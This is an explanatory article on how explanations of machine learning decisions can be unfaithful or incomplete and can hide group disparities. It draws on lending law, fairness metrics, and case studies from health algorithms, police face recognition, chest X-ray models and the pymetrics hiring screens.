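# How explanations of model decisions can be incomplete and mislead about fairness

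## Decisions, explanations and what counts as fair treatment of groups

Banks, employers and hospitals use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or extra medical care. Many accompany each decision with a short explanation of which facts about the person counted for or against them. Researchers in explainable AI study whether such explanations help people understand a model, while researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether a model's decisions affect groups such as women and men equally. The two fields have developed largely separately, as Popoola and Sheppard observe in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), but their subjects overlap in practice. An explanation can misstate or omit what drove a decision, and a model with good average accuracy can still treat one group systematically worse. Someone who reads a sensible explanation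 may therefore wrongly conclude that the model is fair.

An imaginary lender uses a model to score applicants for personal loans. It approves those who score high enough and sends everyone else a letter listing reasons. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) includes a letter of this kind, which a language model wrote for an applicant in a set of German loan records from the 1970s. According to the letter, the assessment found a 70% likelihood of credit risk. The biggest factor was the requested repayment period of 48 months, compared with an average of around 18 months among approved applicants. The next was a low checking account balance, while the applicant's credit history counted in their favour.

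### Scores, thresholds and proxies

The lender starts with records of past loans. Each record holds what the applicant put on the form (income, savings, years in the current job, neighbourhood, and the size and length of the loan) and whether the borrower repaid. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit those recorded outcomes as closely as possible. If long loans went unpaid more often in the past, the model learns to give them lower scores without anyone programming that rule. It can learn any other pattern in the records the same way, including patterns that reflect whom earlier loan officers chose to trust.

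For a new applicant, the model returns a score, here an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. The lender turns scores into decisions by choosing a threshold and approving everyone at or above it. The data do not determine where to set that threshold. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a model that scored the risk of default instead, and they refused credit at a predicted risk of 25%. In a parallel exercise on law school admissions, they rejected applicants at a 50% predicted risk of failing the bar exam. They chose these thresholds to get enough refusals to study, whereas a commercial lender would weigh lost interest against bad debts.

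A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. A lender can keep such attributes out of its model, as Van den Bulck and colleagues did in all their experiments, but other inputs can carry the same information. A permitted input that partly reveals a protected attribute is called a proxy. Neighbourhood is a proxy for race where people of different races live in different places, and years in the current job can be a proxy for sex if women interrupt their careers more often. A model can lower a group's scores through proxies without receiving the protected attribute. But a proxy may also help predict repayment, so the lender cannot delete every input that correlates with race or sex and expect the model to remain usable.

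### What an explanation can get right and wrong

Some models have an intrinsic explanation, which can be read directly from the model. A traditional scorecard, for example, gives the applicant a fixed number of points for each answer and adds them up to get the score, so anyone with the card can see where the applicant fell short. More complex models, such as neural networks or large collections of decision trees, cannot be read this way. Their owners usually run a separate method on the finished model to produce a post-hoc explanation. This may be a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution, or a counterfactual explanation, which names a change to the application that would have reversed the decision. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, find some irony in answering the opacity of one complex system by adding another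 technical layer. Because the method is separate from the model, its explanation can also fail to match how the model made the decision.

Three properties of an explanation are easy to run together. It is faithful if it correctly reports what influenced the decision, complete if it leaves out no factor with a material influence, and plausible if it convinces its reader. Suppose that the lender's model used twenty items from the form and that only two of them moved a certain applicant's score, the repayment period and the neighbourhood. The letter might then contain any of these sentences:

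- "The repayment period you asked for was too long." This is faithful but not complete, because the neighbourhood is missing.
- "Each of the twenty items on your form counted against you." This is complete, since it covers both real factors, but not faithful, because eighteen of the items made no difference.
- "Your employment is not stable enough." Many readers would find this plausible. It is not faithful, because employment had no effect on the score. Martens and colleagues illustrate unfaithful explanations with a similar case, a letter that cites employment stability when the model does not use it at all.

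An applicant who sees only the letter cannot tell the last sentence from the first. Even a lender that uses only faithful sentences has some freedom to choose which explanation to give, because a single decision usually has several satisfactory explanations, as Martens and colleagues point out.

Martens and colleagues list five purposes for explanations: winning acceptance for a system, justifying individual decisions, exposing faulty reasoning so that someone can correct it, improving the model, and helping the people involved learn in the long run. These purposes do not all require the same kind of explanation. Plausible letters are enough for a lender that mainly wants customers to accept its refusals, but an applicant who suspects that the lender has mixed up two files needs an explanation that accurately reflects how the decision was made.

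### One person's refusal and the treatment of groups

An explanation of why a lender refused one person does not show whether the lender treats groups differently, although people often take an answer to one question as an answer to the other. Explaining a single refusal requires that person's application and a way to examine the model. Comparing groups requires the decisions on many applications, a record of each applicant's group and, for most purposes, information on who repaid. A lender could send a thousand refusal letters that all accurately give the repayment period as a reason, and still turn down creditworthy women far more often than creditworthy men. Evidence that the lender treats groups equally would also not explain why it refused a particular applicant.

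Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from the similar question "why am I not credit-worthy". Only the first is about the model. Models often predict well from inputs that correlate with the causes of default without being causes themselves. A denial letter that correctly cites short job tenure therefore describes how the lender scores people, but it doesn't show that staying longer in a job would make the applicant more likely to repay.

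Comparing groups requires a measure. Write A for the applicant's group, S for the score, Y = 1 if the applicant would repay and Y = 0 if not, and Ŷ = 1 if the lender approves and Ŷ = 0 if it refuses. Four quantities recur in the literature:

- The selection rate is the share of a group that the lender approves: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a).
- The false positive rate is the share approved among those who would not repay: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a).
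- The false negative rate is the share refused among those who would repay: P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a).
- Calibration means that a score has the same, correct meaning in each group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s. Of the women with a score of 0.8, 80% repay, and so do 80% of the men.

"Positive" here means approval. In studies that predict default, it means default, so false positives and false negatives trade places, which often causes confusion. The false negative rate matters more to applicants because it is the share of creditworthy people whom the lender turned away. It is hard to measure because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

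Each quantity gives a different idea of equal treatment. Statistical parity, in the definitions that Popoola and Sheppard collect, asks for equal selection rates; US practice takes a closer look when one group's rate falls below four-fifths of the highest. Equalized odds asks for equal false positive and false negative rates. It would be convenient if a good model could satisfy both and be calibrated too, but this is generally impossible when the groups repay at different rates. Part of the reason takes one line of algebra. Let p be the share of a group that would repay. The group's selection rate is then

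(1 − false negative rate) × p + (false positive rate) × (1 − p).

If a model has the same error rates for two groups but the groups have different proportions of good risks, their approval rates must differ. The only exception is a model that approves good and bad risks equally often, which is useless to a lender. Anyone who calls the lender's model fair therefore needs to say which measure of fairness they are using.

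Another way to look for unequal treatment is to change one person's protected attribute, such as switching the sex on an application from female to male, and run the model again with everything else the same. If the model never receives sex as an input, the score cannot change, so the test finds no unequal treatment for any applicant, however unequal the selection rates are. Popoola and Sheppard describe a more demanding version, counterfactual fairness, in which everything in the application that causally depends on the applicant's sex changes too. For example, a woman with a short job tenure after years of caring for children might have had a longer one as a man. This version can detect when a model uses a proxy for sex, but someone first has to specify what depends on what, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

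Swapping and comparing can also disagree in the opposite direction. A model that deducts points from women directly fails even the simple swap, but it may still select women and men at equal rates if the women who apply happen to have higher incomes than the men.

### Legal duties to explain

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for their decisions since long before they used machine learning. The main section of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the U.S. Code's *Scope of prohibition*, forbids creditors to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. It also entitles every rejected applicant to a statement of the specific reasons. Regulation B implements the Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues the official interpretation of the regulation. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*,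 the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so they must be faithful. They need to be only partly complete, because the creditor must include every principal reason but the CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. They do not have to be plausible to the applicant. If the age of the applicant's car was a reason, the letter must name it even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to credit. The creditor does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. However, America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that failing to reach a qualifying score is an insufficient reason.

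The Bureau accepts two methods for identifying the principal reasons when a creditor uses a scoring system, along with any other method that gives substantially similar results. The creditor may list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. The two methods can lead to different letters. Say an applicant earned 10 points for repayment period and 12 for account balance. If people who barely passed average 20 and 18, the shortfalls are 10 and 6, so repayment period comes first. If all applicants average 22 and 26, the shortfalls are 12 and 14, so account balance comes first. When the system scores a dozen factors and the letter lists only four, the choice of average can determine whether a factor is listed at all.

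The Bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but not its section on reasons. Under the old text's "effects test", a neutral lending practice could be unlawful if it disadvantaged a protected group more than others and the creditor could not justify it. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removes that test. Neutral criteria now break the rule only if they are proxies designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disfavouring people by a protected attribute. Age remains the only protected attribute that a scoring system may use as a variable, and an elderly applicant's age may not count against them. The changes took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs are challenging them in federal court, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that briefing runs until 12 January 2027. In May 2025, the Bureau had also withdrawn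 two circulars on the reasons creditors must give for refusals, one of them specifically about complex algorithms, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Creditors must still give reasons, because the statute and the regulation require it.

That duty has never required creditors to compare groups. The effects test gave them a separate reason to do so, but while the new rule is in effect, Regulation B no longer gives them that reason.

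The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right of access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, even though, according to the commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Under paragraph 66 of the judgment, as quoted by datenschutz-notizen, the person may ask for "the procedure and principles actually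 applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form.

Under the words "actually applied", a merely plausible explanation is not enough. It is less certain whether the explanation must also be complete, since it is meant to be concise. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company does not have to hand over the algorithm, and if it claims trade secrets, the matter can go to closed proceedings. The right concerns the data of the person who asks. It does not entitle her to figures on how other people fared or require anyone to compile them.

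Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people subject to decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. They can obtain a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right also concerns one decision at a time and requires no comparison of groups. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. The postponement concerns the obligations attached to high-risk systems, while Article 86 grants a right to the person affected, so it is debatable whether an applicant could already rely on it. December 2027 is the safer date to assume. The amendment is part of a wider legislative package, according to White & Case's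 *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, so the data protection rules may also change.

The same amendment does affect comparisons between groups. A lender can compare selection rates or error rates by ethnicity only if it knows or can estimate its applicants' ethnicity, which European data protection law treats as sensitive information. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain kinds of bias. This makes it easier for a lender to find out how its model treats different groups, but it doesn't give refused applicants a right to see the results.

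## Why a model that is accurate on average can fail one group

A model's overall accuracy is the share of its decisions that turn out to be correct. When the people it scores belong to different groups, this figure is a weighted average of the accuracy in each group:

overall accuracy = (share of A × accuracy in A) + (share of B × accuracy in B),

with another term for every further group. Suppose that the lender receives 10,000 applications, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. The model decides 95% of the applications correctly in A and 75% in B. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 75%, or 93%.

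Someone who knows only the overall accuracy and the group sizes can estimate accuracy closely for group A but not for group B. It must be between 92.2% and 100% for A, but could be anywhere from 30% to 100% for B. The full figures for the imaginary lender are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Would repay | 7,200 | 600 | 7,800 |
| Would repay, but refused | 216 (3%) | 210 (35%) | 426 (5.5%) |
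| Would not repay | 1,800 | 400 | 2,200 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 234 (13%) | 40 (10%) | 274 (12.5%) |
| Correct decisions | 8,550 (95%) | 750 (75%) | 9,300 (93%) |

The model refuses 35% of the creditworthy people in group B and 3% of those in group A. Group B makes up a tenth of the applicants but almost half of the creditworthy people the lender refuses. The letters to those 210 people may all be faithful, but none of them includes the 35% refusal rate. A real lender could not complete the table, because it has no repayment records for the people it refused.

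### Few examples, and inputs that predict differently

Training usually minimises the average error over all the records, so it weights the groups as the formula above does. If the lender's past loans have the same nine-to-one mix, a change to the model that raises accuracy in A by one point corrects 90 decisions. If the change also lowers accuracy in B by eight points, that adds only 80 errors. The average error still falls, so training can favour the change without anyone intending to make the model worse for B.

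Small groups also give noisier estimates. The random error in an estimated repayment rate shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so a rate based on 1,000 borrowers is about three times as uncertain as one based on 9,000. Estimates for subgroups are even noisier. If one borrower in fifty took a loan of over four years, the records include 180 such loans from A and 20 from B, and three extra defaults by chance among the 20 shift the estimated rate by 15 percentage points.

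More records from B would reduce the noise, but they would not help much if an input relates differently to repayment in the two groups and the model is too simple to reflect that. Suppose each extra year in the current job raises the chance of repayment by 2 points in A but makes no difference in B, where many people do seasonal work. A simple model has one weight for job tenure. If tenures are spread the same way in both groups, the weight that best fits the pooled records is 1.8 points per year. That is nearly right for A, but it lowers the scores of people in B with short tenures, even though tenure doesn't predict repayment in B. A more flexible model could learn both patterns, but only if its inputs reveal each person's group. Removing all information about group membership can therefore make this kind of error worse.

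*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has few such entries in their medical records, however high their risk, so the model may work less well for them. This could partly explain why, in earlier research cited by *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, models that predicted deaths in intensive care, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks performed worse for poorer people.

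### The wrong target, and labels that people record unevenly

A model learns to predict the outcome its developers give it, which may differ from the one they care about. US health systems use algorithms to choose patients for care management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex needs. Future need is hard to record, so many of these algorithms predict future cost. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients who had the same risk score from one of these algorithms. The Black patients were sicker, with about 26% more chronic conditions at the score that triggered automatic enrolment.

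Spending depends on access to care as well as on illness, and Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients. A model can therefore predict costs accurately for both groups and still rank sick Black patients too low. Testing its predictions against actual costs would not reveal the problem. A faithful explanation of one patient's low score would not reveal it either, because it might correctly cite low past spending without showing that spending was a poor measure of need.

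Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those given extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a figure that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also reports. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre and warned that other installations might differ. They later developed a corrected version of the algorithm that was more accurate and much fairer.

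Medical societies have since reconsidered the use of race in clinical formulas. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* cites an American Thoracic Society panel, which decided in 2023 that race and ethnicity should not be used to interpret lung tests. That reform would not have fixed the cost algorithm, which did not use race as an input.

Sometimes the target is right but people record it differently for different groups. The lender's staff might call late payers in A before recording a default, but record defaults in B immediately. If 600 of every 1,000 borrowers in B repay and the records show 540, a model that fits the records perfectly underestimates B's repayment rate by six percentage points. Arrest records and past hiring decisions can have the same flaw. The lender would again miss the problem if it tested the model on its own records, because they would contain the same errors.

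### One threshold for everyone

Even a well-calibrated score can produce unequal errors when the lender applies one threshold to everyone. In the lender's figures, 80% of A and 60% of B would repay. A calibrated model whose only input is the applicant's group would give everyone in A a score of 0.8 and everyone in B a score of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the lender would approve all of A and refuse all of B, including the 600 people who would have repaid. Real models use more inputs, but the less informative those inputs are for B, the more closely B's scores cluster around 0.6, and the fewer of its applicants who would repay score above 0.7.

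*Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* reports a test by Glocker and colleagues of how models perform for different groups of patients. They set each model's threshold to give a false positive rate of 20% over all patients together. They then calculated a performance score for each group by subtracting its false positive rate from its true positive rate. For the label "no finding", the score for women was 6.8–7.8% below the average across groups. For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, the score for Black patients was 10.7–11.6% below the average.

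### Face recognition

Public concern about face analysis grew after Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs' error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. NIST found that most algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. But according to its summary, reproduced by Explore AI Ethics (2019), some developers supplied highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable group differences in false positives.

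NIST still runs these tests, and its *FRTE Demographics*, with tables from March 2025, separates two errors that have different causes. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. It depends heavily on image quality, so it can be caused by poor lighting on a dark-skinned traveller or a camera not adjusted for a very tall person. A false positive is a match between two different people, and it occurs even with excellent photographs. One possible cause is that the training data includes too few faces from some group, which can raise that group's similarity scores. Better cameras can therefore reduce false negatives while doing little about false positives.

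To measure false matches, NIST compares good portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. These people are harder to tell apart than an old man and a young woman, and a test full of easy pairs would make the algorithm look more accurate than it is. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons give a false match overall, and then reports how many times higher the false match rate is in the worst group than in the best.

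The UK's National Physical Laboratory ran a similar test on the software that British police forces use to search custody photographs, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how researchers searched for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 images with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. The volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The database held another picture of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914.

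When the person was in the database, the software ranked the right picture first 3,510 times out of 3,513, and its results were nearly perfect for every group. But a search without a threshold always returns someone, even if the person is not in the database. Police can prevent this by setting a minimum similarity score, but the results then differ greatly between groups.

| Threshold | True matches found (all groups) | False positives (all groups) | White people | Asian people | Black men | Black women |
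|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the false positive rate for Asian people is 100 times the rate for white people. A letter from a UK Parliament committee also cites this ratio. The gap is beyond reasonable doubt, but its exact size is uncertain because the standard error of the rate for white people is as large as the rate itself. The overall figure of 2.7% is not accurate for either white people or Black women.

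A false positive harms the person whose custody photograph is wrongly matched, who may become a suspect. Most of these people belong to the same group as the person in the search image, so whom the police search for also affects who is harmed. The laboratory therefore reweighted its searches to match arrest figures. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women then made up 9% of the false top candidates, compared with 37% when all groups were searched for equally often. The laboratory concludes that the mix of search images can matter more than bias in the algorithm. Even after reweighting, Black women's 9% share of the false candidates was well above their share of the arrests, which was only about 1%. White men accounted for 69% of the arrests but 29% of the false candidates.

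According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police forces run around 25,000 searches a month on some 19 million images, at a setting that finds over 99% of true matches. In the laboratory's results, the system did not reach that rate at thresholds above 0.80. The journalists Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

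The Home Office says a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match and that nobody acts on the algorithm's result alone. This safeguard does not always work. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), summarising a Guardian article, reports that police inspectors found investigators who did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to mistaken matches by March 2026.

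### Chest X-rays

Medical imaging models can also match experts' accuracy overall and still have large gaps between groups. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays not labelled by disease. In theory, this makes it less likely to inherit biases from human labels. They used five collections of images from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, and compared the model with three board-certified radiologists on 666 images from Stanford.

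The model matched or outperformed the radiologists on those images. For pleural effusion, it had a 94% chance of ranking a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. But its underdiagnosis rate, the share of ill patients it classed as healthy, varied more between groups than the radiologists' rate did. In the biggest collection, 357,167 images from Boston, the model underdiagnosed women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 more often. Its rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by around 20 percentage points.

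The gaps appeared across many diseases. In the Spanish collection, Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well. Underdiagnosis rates for women and men differed by more than 5 points for 31 of them, with the largest gap, 24.1 points, for multiple nodules. Rates for the youngest adults and the over-80s differed by more than 20 points for 45 of the 48. Some of these figures are based on little data. The largest age gap, 100 points, is for breathing tubes, which appear in only 163 images, perhaps very few of them from young adults.

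Groups with more underdiagnosis tended to have less overdiagnosis, meaning fewer healthy patients classed as ill. A shared threshold would produce this pattern if the model's scores were shifted for some groups. Separate thresholds could then reduce missed illness among young women, but would cause more false alarms. Yang and colleagues point to another possible cause. A simple classifier could use the model's internal numbers to predict whether a patient was female, aged 18 to 40 or Black much better than chance, while the radiologists could predict race barely better than chance. This shows that the model contains the information, but not that it uses the information to diagnose.

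### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises average error across all examples, so each group counts in proportion to its size and training can neglect small groups. Worst-group training instead minimises the highest average error of any group, whatever the group's size. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), do this by giving each group a weight and raising the weights of groups with high error during training. They found that the method alone did little for large neural networks, which can fit every training example perfectly and so leave no group with any training error to correct. It worked much better when they also limited how closely the network could fit the examples.

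Suppose the lender can replace its model with one that is 92% accurate in A and 84% accurate in B. Overall accuracy would drop from 93% to 91.2%, so ordinary training would favour the old model, while worst-group training would favour the new one. The switch would mean 270 more wrong decisions in A and 90 fewer in B. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much more a correct decision matters in B than in A. A strict worst-group rule is extreme because it would accept any loss in A for the smallest gain in B, as long as A did not become the worse-off group.

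The method requires a record of each person's group during training, but not afterwards. It also doesn't correct a badly chosen target. If developers had trained the health algorithm this way, it might have predicted Black patients' costs more accurately, but it would still have predicted costs rather than their health needs.

### When closing a gap helps nobody

A lender whose only goal is equal error rates has an easier option than improving its model for B. It can randomly reject creditworthy applicants in A until it refuses 35% of them too. That adds 2,304 wrongful refusals and gives nobody in B an additional loan. Philosophers call this levelling down. According to *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), it takes something valuable from the better-off group without passing it on to anyone. The objection applies to rules based only on the difference between groups. Worst-group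 training does not encourage levelling down, because making A worse does not reduce the error in B.

One possible defence of levelling down is that equality matters for its own sake, even when nobody is better off for it. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* accepts that a strict egalitarian could argue this, but few people would want a hospital to misread some men's X-rays so that its error rates match. The other defence is that levelling down may bring indirect benefits. If a lender may not use its model on A until the model works equally well for B, the lender has a financial reason to collect better data on B. This is more persuasive, but the lender might instead drop the model and return to loan officers whose errors nobody measures. In the meantime, creditworthy people in A would go without loans.

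Many measures that lower performance for one group still benefit somebody, so they are not levelling down. The lender could approve more creditworthy people in B by lowering the threshold for that group, but it would also make more bad loans, and US rules do not let a scoring system use race or sex for this. Raising the police threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would close the gap in false matches by reducing them most for Black women. But it would open a gap in missed matches, because the share of true matches found would fall from 99.4% to 97.9% for Asian people and from 99.2% to 86.9% for Black people.

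Sometimes a better model removes the conflict. The corrected health algorithm was one example, and the police software may become another. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, in the same laboratory test, the replacement software found every true match and returned no false ones for any group across a range of thresholds. Outside that range the gaps returned, and at one stricter threshold the software found 95.3% of true matches for Black men and 90.2% for Black women. The range that worked in the laboratory may not work as well in practice, because the volunteers' photographs were generally good, whereas police often search with stills from security cameras.

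Better software helps only where people install it. Grother, who works on face recognition at NIST, lists using old algorithms as a risk in slides that show large accuracy gains between 2017 and 2026. The police were using version 5.5 of their software when version 5.9 was available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The manufacturer says its upgrades had significantly reduced bias. In 2026 the parliamentary committee asked the government whether forces outside the pilot of the replacement were still using the old algorithm.

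## How the choice of measure and grouping reveals or hides a disparity

The laboratory counted false matches for Black women and Black men separately, which is how it found that the British police software performed worst on Black women. Anyone who audits a model has to choose which groups to compare, which decisions to count together and which measure to calculate. The same decisions can look fair or unfair depending on these choices.

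### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The simplest audits compare selection rates. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. If an employer interviews 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women, the impact ratio for women is 45/60, or 0.75. The four-fifths rule, the US practice of looking more closely at ratios below 0.8, comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a set of standards for hiring and promotion.

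A low ratio can arise by chance. If the employer interviews four of five men and three of five women, the ratio is also 0.75, but one different decision would have made it 1.0. Auditors therefore add a significance test. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use a common version. Write s₁ and s₂ for the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of applicants, and p̂ for the selection rate of both groups together. Then

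z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p̂ (1 − p̂) (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

If the employer treated both groups alike, z would be above 1.96 or below -1.96 only about 5% of the time. Bommasani and colleagues count a disparity as adverse impact when the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. Both conditions matter. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 60% and 58% give a z of about 9, so the difference is almost certainly real, but it is small, with a ratio of 0.97.

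The ratio can also hide a large difference in rejection rates. An employer that selects 98% of one group and 90% of another passes with a ratio of 0.92, although it rejects people in the second group five times as often. The ratio doesn't account for who is qualified, either. The imaginary lender approves 80.2% of group A and 43% of group B, a ratio of 0.54. But a lender that never made a mistake would approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B, and would still fail with a ratio of 0.75.

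A ratio below 0.8 doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer can defend a selection procedure by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The rule's use as a trigger for scrutiny is also now in doubt. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination. The Justice Department argues that the guidelines pushed employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, voted on 8 December 2026 to rescind the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers remain liable under Title VII for practices with a disparate impact, according to the same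 article, and other agencies can keep applying the guidelines, according to National Law Review.

### Adding different jobs together

Suppose that one company's software screens applicants for two jobs, and that 1,000 people from each group apply for each job.

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 0.71 |
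| Job 2 | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Both jobs | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 1.0 |

The selection rates for each job fail the four-fifths rule, and with a z of about 9, neither disparity is likely to be due to chance. Yet an auditor who combines the jobs finds exactly equal selection rates. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of software that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The warehouse recommendations don't help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

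Pooling jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose a model recommends 80% of applicants for Job 1 and 20% for Job 2, regardless of group. If 800 people in group A apply for Job 1 and 200 for Job 2, while 200 people in group B apply for Job 1 and 800 for Job 2, the pooled recommendation rates are 68% for A and 32% for B, a ratio of 0.47.

When applicants choose their own jobs and each job has its own model, the separate figures show what each model does. But auditors sometimes need the pooled figures instead. If a recruiter steered group B towards Job 2, for example, the pooled figures would reveal the problem.

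### The pymetrics study

Bommasani and colleagues could make this comparison with real decisions because they obtained data from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. The data cover 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants play 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model uses an applicant's game results to produce a score between 0 and 1. Pymetrics recommends applicants who score above 0.5, and 58.2% of applicants to the average position do. The average position attracts 2,404 applications, so an employer is unlikely to look at anyone pymetrics does not recommend.

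Bommasani and colleagues found gaps in selection rates large enough to prompt scrutiny under US standards when they examined each position separately, but not when they pooled the data. The pooled result matched an earlier comparison across all applications by pymetrics' own researchers. The gaps appeared even though the games do not use names or CVs and pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model.

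| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for many tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |

Hundreds of tests will produce some significant results by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It requires stronger evidence from each test so that false alarms should make up no more than about 5% of the significant results. The correction reduced the number of positions counted as having adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82, or 10.62% of those tested. The uncorrected figures still matter because an enforcement agency might investigate any employer with a low ratio.

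Those 82 positions were popular, with 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of all applications from that group, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. The positions with adverse impact against Asian applicants received 14.74% of all applications from Asian applicants. If Black and Asian applicants to all these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

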